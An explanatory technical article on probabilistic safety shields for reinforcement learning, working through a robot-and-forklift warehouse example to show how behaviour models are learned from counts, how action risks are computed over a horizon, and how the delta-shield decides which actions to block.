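# Probabilistic Safety Shields Built from Learned Models of Other Agents

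## What a probabilistic shield does

A probabilistic safety shield is a software component that sits between a decision-making agent and its environment. For each action available to the agent, the shield stores the probability that the action leads to an accident, assuming the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards. It blocks actions whose accident probability is too high and lets the agent choose among the rest. The probabilities come from a model of the environment. Much of that model describes how other vehicles, machines or people behave, which engineers estimate from observation.

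Researchers mostly pair shields with reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In a warehouse or on a road, some of the actions it tries while learning can hurt someone. Designers can penalize accidents in the reward, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a trained agent acting on the best knowledge it has is then not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. A shield works from outside the agent and doesn't need access to how the agent chooses its actions.

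Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the probabilistic version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), first posted as a preprint in 2018. They tried it on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse where forklifts share narrow corridors.

### Choice, chance and accidents

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and known probabilities for the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

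A policy is a rule that determines which action, or which random mix of actions, the agent takes after any history. An MDP alone does not determine how likely an accident is, because it leaves the agent's choices open. Once a policy is fixed, every course of events has a definite probability. If T is the set of accident states, each policy therefore has a probability of ever reaching T from a given starting state. The lowest of these probabilities over all policies is the minimum probability of an accident, which a perfectly careful agent would achieve. The highest is the maximum probability, which a perfectly reckless agent would produce. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls these V_min and V_max.

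For agents that move around, Jansen and colleagues start from an arena, a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are the possible moves between them. The shield can block the actions of only one agent, the controlled agent, which they call the "avatar". They call every other agent an adversary, even if it isn't hostile, such as a forklift on its ordinary rounds. Each state of the MDP records where everyone is and whose turn it is. In a decision state, the controlled agent chooses its action. On an adversary's turn, the model draws the adversary's move at random, with probabilities based on its estimated habits.

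### A robot and a forklift

A small warehouse example with invented numbers shows the whole method. The warehouse has three places: a junction J, a crossing point X and a side aisle Y. The robot, the controlled agent, is at J, and its goal is to get past X. A forklift is at Y. In each round, the robot moves first and either crosses (moves to X) or waits (stays at J). The forklift then moves to X with probability 0.10, moves to J with probability 0.02, or stays at Y with probability 0.88. If the two are ever in the same place, they collide.

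| Robot | Forklift | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses to X | moves to X | 0.10 | collision at X |
| crosses to X | moves to J | 0.02 | robot safe from then on |
| crosses to X | stays at Y | 0.88 | robot safe from then on |
| waits at J | moves to X | 0.10 | way clear, no further danger |
| waits at J | moves to J | 0.02 | collision at J |
| waits at J | stays at Y | 0.88 | same choice again |

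A robot that survives the forklift's move while at X is safe afterwards. If the forklift enters X while the robot waits, the robot can then cross safely. The robot returns to where it started only in the last row, so a policy can vary only how long the robot waits before crossing.

This makes the minimum and maximum easy to work out by hand. A robot that crosses at once has an accident with probability 0.10. For a robot that waits for as long as the forklift stays put, call the accident probability w. In each round it faces a 0.02 chance of collision and a 0.88 chance of being back in the same position, so w = 0.02 + 0.88w, which gives w = 0.02/0.12, or about 0.167. In between, a robot that plans to wait n rounds and then cross has an accident with probability

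1/6 − (1/15) · 0.88ⁿ.

The formula gives 0.10 at n = 0 and 0.108 at n = 1, and its value rises towards 1/6 as n grows. A policy that chooses randomly between waiting and crossing has an accident probability that is an average of these values. The minimum probability of an accident from the junction is therefore 0.10, and the maximum is about 0.167.

Crossing is the careful choice here, even though a single round of waiting carries only a fifth of the risk. The comparison covers the whole future, and a robot that waits may still have to cross later.

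### Writing it down: F, G and P

Papers on shields state their requirements in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for claims about how events unfold over time. They mostly use two operators, F ("eventually") and G ("always"). If T is the set of accident states, a run satisfies F T if it reaches a state in T at some point, and G not-T if it never does. Many papers, including the one by Jansen and colleagues, write ◇T instead of F T. Every run satisfies exactly one of F T and G not-T, so their probabilities add up to one.

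The bounded version, F≤h T, means that the run reaches T within h steps, where h is called the horizon. For the robot that keeps waiting, the probability of F≤1 T is 0.02, that of F≤2 T is 0.02 + 0.88 · 0.02 = 0.0376, and that of F≤10 T is about 0.12. The probability approaches the unbounded value of 0.167 as h grows. Throughout the example, h counts rounds, but model checkers, the programs that compute whether or with what probability a model satisfies a formal specification, count transitions. In a turn-taking model, each agent's move is a separate transition, so one round of robot and forklift takes two transitions.

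The operator P bounds a probability, so P≤λ [F T] means that the probability of eventually reaching an accident state is at most λ, the safety bound. Jansen and colleagues use a collision probability of 0.5% as an illustration. A designer of a self-driving taxi who accepts that probability would write P≤0.005 [F T].

For an MDP, the bound in this formula has to hold for all policies, according to *The P operator*, a page in the manual of the model checker PRISM. At the junction, P≤0.12 [F T] is false because a robot that waits indefinitely has a 0.167 probability of reaching T. Other policies, such as crossing at once, respect the bound. A shield can exclude the policies that break it, since blocking an action in a state rules out every policy that would have used that action there. In PRISM, the queries Pmin=? [F T] and Pmax=? [F T] return the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies.

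### The classical shield

The first shields were for hardware and did not use probabilities. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for designs too complex to verify completely. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, which may have to account for car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighbouring lights and the weather. The controller must never give both roads green at once, must give both red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must never switch green from one road to the other without first giving both red for a moment. The shield corrects the controller's outputs when they would break one of these rules.

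Bloem and colleagues require a shield to have two properties. The first is correctness, which means that the combined system always satisfies the rules. Correctness alone is not enough, because a circuit that held both lights at red forever would satisfy all three rules but be useless. The second property is minimum interference, which means that the shield changes the design's output only when necessary, and then as little as possible.

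Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, carried both properties over to RL. Their shield comes from solving a game between the agent and its environment, in which the environment may make any move that the model does not rule out, however unlikely. An algorithm starts from the accident states and works backwards. It repeatedly adds every state in which the environment can answer any action by the agent with a move into the set collected so far, until no such states are left. The remaining states form the winning region, and from each of them the agent can avoid accidents forever. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the run inside the winning region whatever the environment does.

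Working backwards matters because the last chance to prevent an accident often comes well before the accident. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres. While its valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and possibly none flow out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to 6 litres before it can be closed. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

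The shield guarantees that no accident happens during or after training, whatever the learning algorithm does, as long as the environment behaves in ways the model permits. Alshiekh and colleagues also show that the shield is no stricter than necessary. For any action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, where taking that action would leave a non-zero probability of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

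The difficulty is that the algorithm treats any move with a non-zero probability as possible. At the junction, the forklift can enter X if the robot crosses, or turn into J if the robot waits. Both choices can end in a collision, so the algorithm classes the starting state as dangerous and the list of allowed actions is empty. The values 0.10 and 0.02 don't affect this result, which would be the same if the forklift turned into J once in a billion rounds. Könighofer and colleagues state that where no safe action exists, it is formally impossible to compute a shield, and the practical solution is to lower the requirements.

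Deleting the forklift's rare turn into J from the model would make waiting perfectly safe in the model, so the classical shield would allow it. But the shield would also forbid crossing while the forklift stood at Y, and since in the worst case the forklift stands there forever, the robot might never get across. The guarantee also wouldn't cover the real forklift, which does sometimes turn into J. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same problem for sensors that occasionally fail. A model without failures is too optimistic, while a worst-case model in which the sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

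The worst-case view, which treats every possible move as one that will happen, is reasonable if no one has the data to estimate probabilities or if the other party is trying to cause a collision. Using it with an ordinary forklift means ignoring information that the operator could have.

### The probabilistic shield

Jansen and colleagues keep the probabilities. They argue that complete safety cannot be assumed achievable in many settings, and that an agent that never takes any risk is unrealistic in most of them, so they treat safety as a matter of degree. A fixed limit on risk could block every action in a state where all options are bad, even though one of them is still the best available. They therefore compare each action with the safest one in the same state, and block it if its risk exceeds a certain multiple of the safest action's risk. A parameter δ sets that multiple. The safest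 action always passes this test, so at least one action is always allowed. At the junction, the robot keeps at least one of its two options, whereas the classical shield left it with none. Whether it keeps both depends on δ and on how many rounds ahead the risk is computed.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues stress that applying such a rule state by state does not by itself keep the probability of an accident over a whole run below a chosen bound.

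Jansen and colleagues credit a team led by Maxime Bouton with independently developing a similar approach for autonomous driving, published in 2019, though without addressing how the computation scales. Earlier researchers had computed "permissive" policies, which meet probabilistic requirements while leaving the agent several actions to choose from. According to Jansen and colleagues, finding these policies takes even more computation than the model checking that a shield needs. Probabilistic shielding is still in use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that normally allows an action if some continuation keeps the next h steps free of violations with at least a required probability. This threshold is fixed, whereas Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one.

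Jansen and colleagues first record how each adversary moves in small training arenas. They turn the counts into a behaviour model, which gives the probabilities of the adversary's next move from its own position and the rough position of the controlled agent. They then combine the behaviour models with the map of the actual site to form a safety-relevant MDP, which keeps positions and turns but drops everything that matters only for reward, such as which packages are still waiting for collection. For each action in each decision state of this MDP, a model checker computes the action risk, which is the lowest probability of an accident within the horizon that is still achievable after the action. The δ rule converts the risks into a list of allowed actions for each state. The shield stores the risks in a lookup table, so an operator can change δ later without recomputing them. Finally, the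 learning agent works on its actual task, choosing only from the allowed actions at each decision state. All the later steps treat the probabilities in the behaviour models as correct. If the real forklift turns into J five times as often as in the model, the computed risks will still be exact for the model but not for the real forklift.

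## Learning a probabilistic model of the other agents

In the method of Jansen and colleagues, engineers estimate the forklift's probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88 by counting its moves in small arenas that resemble the real site. They keep recording until they are confident that more data would not change the frequencies much.

### Zones and counts

An adversary's next move often depends on where the controlled agent is. For example, a forklift driver who sees the robot in the crossing will probably brake. Keeping separate counts for every pair of positions would capture this dependence, but a site with 200 places has 40,000 pairs, and most would rarely occur during recording.

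Jansen and colleagues instead group the controlled agent's positions into eight zones, according to whether they are near the adversary or far from it, north or south of it, and east or west of it. Formally, there is a finite set C of "colours", and for each place v a function z_v assigns one of these colours to every place in the arena. If z_v(x) = z_v(y), an adversary at v is assumed to behave much the same whether the controlled agent is at x or at y. With eight zones, the 40,000 pairs shrink to 1,600 combinations of place and zone.

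Let N((v, v′), c) be the number of times the adversary moved from v to v′ while the controlled agent was in zone c. The behaviour model B divides each count by the total for the same place and zone:

B(v, c)(v, v′) = N((v, v′), c) / Σᵤ N((v, u), c).

The sum runs over all places u that the adversary can reach from v in one move, including v itself, since staying put counts as a move. Suppose the engineers record 50 moves of a forklift at Y while the robot is near. The forklift goes to X five times, turns into J once and stays at Y 44 times. The formula gives probabilities of 5/50 = 0.10 for going to X, 1/50 = 0.02 for turning into J and 44/50 = 0.88 for staying at Y. The warehouse example used these numbers whether the robot had moved to X or stayed at J, so it treats the two places as one zone.

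Jansen and colleagues mention the softmax function as an alternative to plain division. In a common form, softmax gives a move with frequency f the weight exp(f/τ), where the engineers choose the "temperature" τ, and then divides by the sum of the weights. A low temperature exaggerates the probability of the adversary's most frequent move, while a high one makes the probabilities more equal. For the forklift, τ = 0.2 gives about 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, while τ = 1 gives about 0.24, 0.22 and 0.53. With a fixed τ, these estimates generally don't approach the true probabilities, however many moves the engineers record. Plain division seems the better default because a shield needs accurate probabilities.

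The counts depend on the robot's zone, so the robot or a stand-in has to be present during recording, before there is a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar objection to collecting data with an RL agent and computing the shield afterwards, because nothing keeps the data collection safe. In a warehouse, a person could drive the robot during recording.

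### How much data is enough

Fifty observations are not many. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, another version of the same work, point to Hoeffding's inequality for an upper bound on the data needed. For n independent observations of a move with true probability p, the observed frequency differs from p by ε or more with probability at most

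2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 0.05 gives the margin of error at 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). The number of observations needed for a given margin is therefore n = ln 40 / (2ε²), so halving the margin requires four times as many observations. With 50 observations the margin is ±0.19, so the forklift's probability of turning into J could be anything from 0 to 0.21. A margin of ±0.05 requires 738 observations, and one of ±0.01 requires 18,445.

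Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any p, it gives wider intervals than necessary for rare moves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which follows from the exact distribution of the counts. With 50 observations, the 95% interval is 0.0005 to 0.107 for a turn into J seen once, and 0.033 to 0.218 for a move to X seen five times.

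Even with the narrower interval, 50 observations are not enough to tell whether crossing the junction at once or waiting is safer. Let p_X and p_J be the forklift's true probabilities of moving to X and J. A robot that crosses at once has an accident with probability p_X, and a robot that waits until the forklift moves has one with probability p_J/(p_X + p_J). If p_X is 0.10, crossing is safer only if p_J is above about 0.011, and the interval for p_J contains values on both sides of that threshold.

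These sample sizes apply to each combination of place and zone separately. A training arena with 20 places and eight zones has 160 combinations, so a margin of ±0.05 for all of them takes about 118,000 observations, and ±0.01 takes almost three million. Those totals assume that observations are spread evenly, but the forklift spends most of its time far from the robot, while the shield mostly requires data on how it moves nearby. The 95% confidence level also applies to each probability separately. With three possible moves per combination, there are 480 intervals, and on average up to 24 of them may miss the true value. A guarantee that covers all of them at once requires wider intervals or more data.

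Two recent sets of experiments suggest that the shortage of data matters in practice. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the model estimate improved most slowly in the one environment out of five that contained another moving agent, an aircraft that changes altitude at random. The paper attributes this to such an opponent requiring more data than static obstacles. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed shields from plain frequencies, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. At small and moderate sample sizes, these shields frequently missed the required probability of safety, even though the agents often earned high rewards. The team measured safety on only 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three training runs, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the arithmetic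 above. They address the problem by computing the shield from intervals, as a robust MDP.

### Choosing how coarse the zones should be

Using fewer zones puts more observations in each, which reduces the margin of error but introduces bias. Suppose the forklift driver brakes for a robot at X, and so enters X with probability 0.04 when the robot is there and 0.16 when it is at J. If the engineers treat J and X as one zone and record equally often with the robot at each, the estimate will approach 0.10. This is wrong for both positions and overstates the danger of crossing by 0.06.

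With 200 observations, the single zone has a margin of ±0.10 by Hoeffding's inequality, while two zones with 100 observations each have ±0.14. The two options are close enough that merging the zones is defensible, because chance can easily produce an error larger than the 0.06 bias from merging. With 5,000 observations, the margins shrink to ±0.019 and ±0.027, and the unchanged bias is by far the larger error. It therefore makes sense to begin with coarse zones and split them as the data come in, starting with the zones near the adversary, where collisions happen.

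A model that merges near and far positions can also make an adversary look less dangerous than it is. A Pac-Man ghost, for example, might chase the controlled agent when it is near and wander when it is far. The estimate for a merged zone also depends on where the controlled agent was during recording. If the robot had spent 90% of the recorded rounds at J, the same driver would have produced an estimate of about 0.15 instead of 0.10. The robot will probably spend its time differently again once it operates with a shield.

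### Moves that never occur in the data

If the forklift had not turned into J during the 50 observations, the formula would have given that move a probability of 0. Yet if the true probability is 0.02, a sample of 50 contains no turn into J with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Such a sample would still support an upper limit of about 5.8%. This is the largest p for which 50 observations with no turn into J still have a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05. To lower this limit to 1%, the engineers would need 299 observations without a turn into J, and for 0.1% they would need 2,995.

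A zero in the model reverses the shield's assessment of the junction, because waiting at J now appears to carry no risk. The shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, and any multiple of zero is zero, so it blocks crossing for every δ above 0. The robot then has to wait until the forklift has gone to X. The real forklift does sometimes turn into J, so this policy has an accident probability of 0.167, the highest of any policy the robot could follow. Stopping data collection once the frequencies settle doesn't prevent this error, because an estimate of zero looks stable until the move happens for the first time.

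The usual remedy is smoothing. The engineers add a number m of imaginary observations to the count of every possible move before dividing. With n real observations and k possible moves, a move seen N times gets the probability

(N + m) / (n + km).

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this formula, in slightly different notation, for one of its estimators, and sets m to 9 in its experiments. The table shows the formula's results for a forklift that went to X five times and stayed at Y 45 times. The last column is the accident probability in the resulting model for a robot that waits as long as the forklift stays put. For a robot that crosses at once, the accident probability equals the forklift's probability of moving to X.

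| Imaginary observations per move (m) | Moves to X | Moves to J | Stays at Y | Accident if the robot keeps waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.019 | 0.868 | 0.143 |
| 9 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.701 | 0.391 |

With m = 1, the estimates happen to be close to the true values, and crossing is again the safer choice. With m = 9, the model gives the forklift a probability of more than 1/9 of turning into J, although nobody has ever seen it do so. This effect fades as the real counts grow, but until then the choice of m can determine what the shield allows, and nothing in the data indicates which m is right. In one of the same paper's test environments, where an ant must get past a predator, the agent whose shield used these smoothed estimates almost never left the area around its starting point. Heavy smoothing would have that effect, since it makes slipping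 towards the predator look likely wherever there are few observations, but it may not be the only cause.

Smoothing also requires a list of the possible moves, which are the edges of the arena. A move missing from the arena, such as a forklift cutting across a packing area that the map shows as blocked, still has probability zero for any value of m.

Without such a list, no number of observations can prove that a move is impossible, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out. A common workaround, which they describe, is to assume that every possible move has at least some minimum probability. If the lower confidence limits of the moves seen so far add up to more than one minus this minimum, then no other move is possible, at the chosen level of confidence. For the forklift that was never seen turning into J, the lower limits are 0.033 for X and 0.782 for staying, which add up to 0.815.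 So 50 observations can rule out a further move only on the assumption that its probability would be above 0.185. That is too high to be useful for a shield that has to deal with rare events, so the engineers would need far more data.

### What the model assumes

Counting gives the right answer in the long run only if the adversary's behavior meets the formula's assumptions. The engineers can check most of these assumptions against the same recordings.

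The model assumes that the next move depends only on place and zone, but real forklifts also have loads, routes and schedules. In the model, a forklift at Y leaves with probability 0.12 in every round, however long it has been there, so it stays for a little over eight rounds on average. Suppose instead that it is at Y to load pallets and loading always takes eight rounds. Its overall frequencies could look almost the same, and the figure of 0.10 would still be roughly right on average. But a robot that crosses before loading finishes would run no risk, and one that crosses in the round when loading finishes would meet the forklift at X about five times out of six.

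The engineers can expose this problem by looking at how long the stops last. More generally, they can split the counts by whatever they suspect matters and compare the parts. If the forklift carried a load in 25 of the 50 observations, and all five moves to X were among those 25, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about 5% of the time. That would be a reason to collect more data, and perhaps to make "loaded" part of the forklift's state, which would double the number of combinations to estimate. The same concern affects the sample sizes, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations. The 50 moves at Y include only six departures. If the length of a stop is fixed in advance, the 44 rounds of standing still carry much less information than 44 separate decisions would.

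In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) build some of this memory into the model. Their adversaries choose whole tasks, such as driving the length of a corridor, and carry them out move by move. The behaviour model gives the probability of each task wherever an adversary has to choose, and engineers can set these probabilities from knowledge of the site or learn them in smaller arenas. A forklift halfway down a corridor therefore doesn't turn round at random, as it can in a model of single moves. But the task probabilities depend only on the adversary's own place, not on the controlled agent's zone, so the model can't represent a driver who picks a different route because the robot is in the way. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative or truly hostile adversaries may require a model that takes in more of the situation.

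The other agents' behaviour also has to be stable. Comparing the counts from the first and second halves of the recording period is a simple check, but it can't detect changes that begin later. For example, drivers may stop braking for the robot once they learn that it always gives way, in which case the robot's presence has changed the behaviour that the model describes. Updating the counts during operation is one way to account for such changes.

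The model also leaves out adversaries' reactions to one another, because each adversary's behaviour model ignores where the others are. Suppose two forklifts usually drive in convoy. After the first has passed through X, the model still gives the second a probability of 0.10 of entering X in the next round, although it is almost certain to follow. A robot that crosses behind the first forklift because the way looks clear is likely to hit the second. Engineers can test for this by counting the second forklift's moves separately for the rounds just after the first has moved to X.

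Finally, a model learned in a small arena applies to a large one only if the two are similar. In the formula, v is a place in one particular arena, so using the model elsewhere requires deciding which places are alike, for instance by treating all side aisles that open onto a crossing as the same. Traffic may also differ. A forklift alone in a training hall never has to queue, while Jansen and colleagues describe the area near the exit of their simulated warehouse as crowded because every unit has to deliver there. The best check is to compare the model with a sample of moves from the actual site. If the model assigns the turn into J a probability of 0.02, 500 observations at the real crossing should include about ten such turns. If the model is right, twenty or more would occur well under 1% of the time.

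Jansen and colleagues transferred models from small arenas to larger ones, including a Pac-Man maze of 27 by 25 cells with four ghosts. Agents with the resulting shields scored higher than agents without them, so the models were evidently good enough to be useful. But scores don't measure how accurate the probabilities were, and the ghosts and forklifts were simulated, so they had none of the reasons that drivers have to change their habits.

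### Learning the whole model from traces

Counting by place and zone requires engineers to define the states first. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm determines the states instead. An RL agent explores the environment, and each episode produces a trace, the sequence of its actions and the states it reached. An abstraction function removes everything irrelevant to safety. In the paper's grid environments, it keeps the terrain type and which of the four neighbouring cells contain a pit, and drops the coordinates.

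An existing algorithm, IOALERGIA, then turns the traces into an MDP. It first arranges them in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a branch, and labels each edge with the number of traces that pass along it. Dividing these counts by their totals would give an MDP, but one that never returns to an earlier state. The algorithm therefore merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows each. Nodes that can't be merged become separate states. Finally, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals, as Jansen and colleagues do.

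This method can discover memory that the engineers didn't think of. A forklift that has just arrived at Y and one that is about to finish loading both produce the observation "forklift at Y", but with enough traces the method would distinguish them because different things happen next. It also needs no map of the environment.

Tappler and colleagues note that the learned MDP approaches the true one as the number of traces goes to infinity, but there is no guarantee for any finite number. The learned MDP can also be larger than the environment itself, as it was in the three smallest of their grids with walls. This happens mainly because the abstraction makes different cells look alike, so the algorithm needs extra states to tell them apart by their history.

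An action that the agent has never tried in a given state has no counts, so the model needs an assumption about its outcome. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the state unchanged, because a shield that blocked everything unknown would prevent exploration. For the final shield, they assume that every untried action leads to a violation. They also concede that the agent has to experience some violations before the model can contain them. In a warehouse, that would mean real collisions, unless the traces come from a simulator.

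They tested the method on 24 grids with slippery cells and pits, in three layouts of eight sizes each, and repeated every experiment 30 times. After every 1,000 episodes they learned a new MDP from all the traces so far and computed a new shield, which looked two steps ahead. In two of the layouts, the shield made hardly any difference on the three smallest grids but clearly helped on the larger ones. On the largest grid with walls, the shielded agents reached the goal reliably in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while agents without a shield did not do so consistently even after 30,000. In the third layout, where the pits were further from the best routes, the shield made almost no difference at any size.

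None of these grids contained another agent. The only randomness was slipping, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the cell, so it is an open question how well the method would work with forklifts. It would probably need many more traces, because the abstraction would have to include the forklifts' positions. The learned MDP also represents the layout and the behaviour of any other agents in a single model, so if the warehouse moved its shelves, the engineers would have to collect new traces. If they had a separate model of the forklift, they could combine it with the new map.

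*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires a complete list of states and the possible transitions between them, and estimates only the probabilities, from counts gathered while the agent is learning. This avoids the problem of unknown states, and knowing the possible transitions makes smoothing possible. But the method keeps separate counts for every state and action in the whole environment so, unlike with zones, what the agent learns about a forklift at one crossing doesn't help at the next.

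## Computing the risk of each action and deciding which to block

A behaviour model gives the probabilities of a forklift's next move, but deciding whether to block an action requires the probability that it leads to a collision some rounds later. A backward calculation through the safety-relevant MDP gives this probability. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding from these risks which actions to allow, and the rules can give different results for the same pair of actions.

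### Building the safety-relevant MDP

A state of the safety-relevant MDP records each agent's place and whose turn it is, so n places and m adversaries give n^(m+1) combinations of places and m + 1 possible turns. The junction example has three places and one forklift, which gives 3² · 2 = 18 states. The nine states in which it is the robot's turn are decision states, although in three of them the robot and the forklift have already collided, so no decision remains.

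In a decision state, the controlled agent has one action for each connection leading out of its place. A connection from a place to itself lets it wait. The chosen action moves the agent along that connection with certainty, and the turn passes to the first adversary. The MDP draws each adversary's next place from that adversary's behaviour model, using the controlled agent's new zone. After the last adversary has moved, the controlled agent has its turn again. Only the controlled agent chooses actions, so a policy for the MDP is a policy for that agent.

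Each state lists the robot's zone, the forklift's zone and whose turn it is, so the junction example starts in (J, Y, robot). Crossing leads to (X, Y, forklift). From there, the forklift's move leads to (X, X, robot) with probability 0.10, to (X, J, robot) with probability 0.02 and to (X, Y, robot) with probability 0.88. Only the state with both vehicles at X is a collision. Because J and X are separate zones and the model draws the forklift's move after the robot has moved, the model can represent a driver who brakes for a robot at X.

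The accident set T is a set of states, so every accident must be identifiable from the positions in a single state. Two vehicles that swap places in a narrow corridor must meet on the way, but they are never in the same place at the end of a round. The turn-taking model counts this swap as a collision because the robot moves onto the forklift's place before the forklift has left. For the same reason, the model overestimates the risk for a robot that closely follows a departing forklift.

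### Leaving out the rewards

The learning agent also has to track which packages are still waiting, because it earns a reward for each one it delivers. Jansen and colleagues represent the packages with tokens. Each connection in the arena can carry a token that is active or inactive, and the agent earns the token's reward by using the connection while the token is active. A model that included the tokens would need a copy of every state for each combination of active and inactive tokens. With 20 packages there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so the junction's 18 states would become almost 19 million.

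The tokens don't affect who collides with whom, so the safety-relevant MDP leaves them out. For the classic Pac-Man arena, Jansen and colleagues estimate that the safety-relevant MDP has roughly 10¹² states and the full one 10⁵⁰. Five agents on about 180 places would give 10¹² states by the formula above. The remaining factor of 10³⁸ is about 2¹²⁶, the number of combinations that 126 tokens, each either eaten or not, would produce. Even 10¹² states are too many to process at once, so Jansen and colleagues use further techniques to shrink the problem.

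Leaving the tokens out of the model gives exact risks only if the tokens don't affect safety. In a real warehouse, drivers head for shelves where packages are waiting, and a loaded robot may need longer to stop. A model without tokens averages over the drivers' destinations and omits the robot's load. Engineers can add this information back, but doing so makes the model larger.

### Working backwards from the horizon

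Let V_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of an accident within the next k transitions, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is an accident state. If s is any other state and k is 0, it is 0, because no time is left for anything to happen. For larger k, the risk of taking action a in state s is

R_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V_k(s) is the smallest of these risks over all available actions. On an adversary's turn there is only one action, so taking the smallest value changes nothing. A model checker starts with k = 0 and fills in the values for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the horizon. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same recursion for the probability of staying safe, so it takes the largest value over the actions instead of the smallest.

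At the junction, two transitions make up one round. Let V(h) be the lowest risk for a robot at J with the forklift at Y and h rounds left. Crossing has a risk of 0.10 for any horizon of at least one round. A robot that waits has a 0.02 chance of collision and a 0.88 chance of facing the same choice with one round fewer, so waiting has a risk of 0.02 + 0.88 · V(h−1), and

V(h) = min(0.10, 0.02 + 0.88 · V(h−1)), with V(0) = 0.

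| Rounds left (h) | Risk of crossing | Risk of waiting | Safest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | wait |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0376 | wait |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.0531 | wait |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.0986 | wait |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.1067 | cross |
| 9 or more | 0.10 | 0.1080 | cross |

With up to seven rounds left, waiting is the safest choice because the robot can keep waiting until the horizon ends, and the calculation doesn't count the risk of crossing after that. With eight or more rounds left, continuing to wait is riskier than crossing at once, which agrees with the unbounded calculation.

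In practice, a shield looks up the h-round risk again at every decision instead of counting down from h to zero, so the horizon always ends h rounds ahead. A shield that used h = 3 and allowed only the safest action would make the robot wait in every round until the forklift moved. This policy has the highest accident probability over a whole run, 0.167, even though waiting has the lowest three-round risk at each decision.

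Jansen and colleagues use a horizon of only ten steps, partly because errors in the learned probabilities accumulate over longer horizons, and partly because the probability of an accident over an unlimited time is often one in their examples. A ghost will eventually catch a Pac-Man that plays forever, whatever its first move, so every move would have the same unbounded risk, and comparing risks could not separate good moves from bad ones. But ten steps were too few in the harder mazes, where three or four ghosts could still encircle Pac-Man.

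In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between two neighbouring decision states. This is best read as a minimum. The robot at the junction decides in every round, so h = 2 would satisfy the recommendation, but the ranking of its two actions doesn't settle until h = 8. It is more cautious to increase h until the ranking of actions stops changing in the states that matter most, if the computation allows it.

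### The δ-shield

Let r(a) be the action risk of a in some decision state, and r* the smallest action risk in that state. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows action a exactly if

δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

With δ = 1, only actions with the smallest risk pass. With δ = 0, the left side is always zero, so every action passes. For values in between, the rule allows actions whose risk is at most 1/δ times the smallest risk, so δ = 0.5 allows up to twice the smallest risk and δ = 0.1 up to ten times.

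At the junction with h = 3, waiting has the smallest risk, 0.0531, so the shield allows crossing only if δ · 0.10 ≤ 0.0531, or δ ≤ 0.531. This limit is 0.2 with h = 1 and 0.986 with h = 7. From h = 9 on, crossing is the safest action and is always allowed, while waiting is allowed only if δ is at most 0.10/0.108, or about 0.926. The effect of δ therefore depends on the horizon. With δ = 0.6, the shield forbids crossing at h = 3 but allows both actions at h = 9.

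The papers' informal descriptions of the threshold δ can mislead because they don't match the formal definition. Jansen and colleagues write in their introduction that the shield blocks an action if it increases the probability of a violation "by more than a threshold δ", and Könighofer and colleagues use similar words. That describes a difference, so a larger δ would make the shield more lenient, but the formal definition is a ratio, and a larger δ makes the shield stricter. A programmer who implemented the rule as the introduction words it and set δ to 0.9 for a strict shield would get one that allowed almost every action, because hardly any action raises the risk by 90 percentage points.

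The risk calculation comes before the shield blocks anything, and it assumes that after each action the agent acts as safely as possible. The risks would be wrong if the shield then blocked the actions that the calculation relied on. Jansen and colleagues prove that the risks don't change, because the shield never blocks the safest action in any state. This also lets them compute the shield's entry for each state separately.

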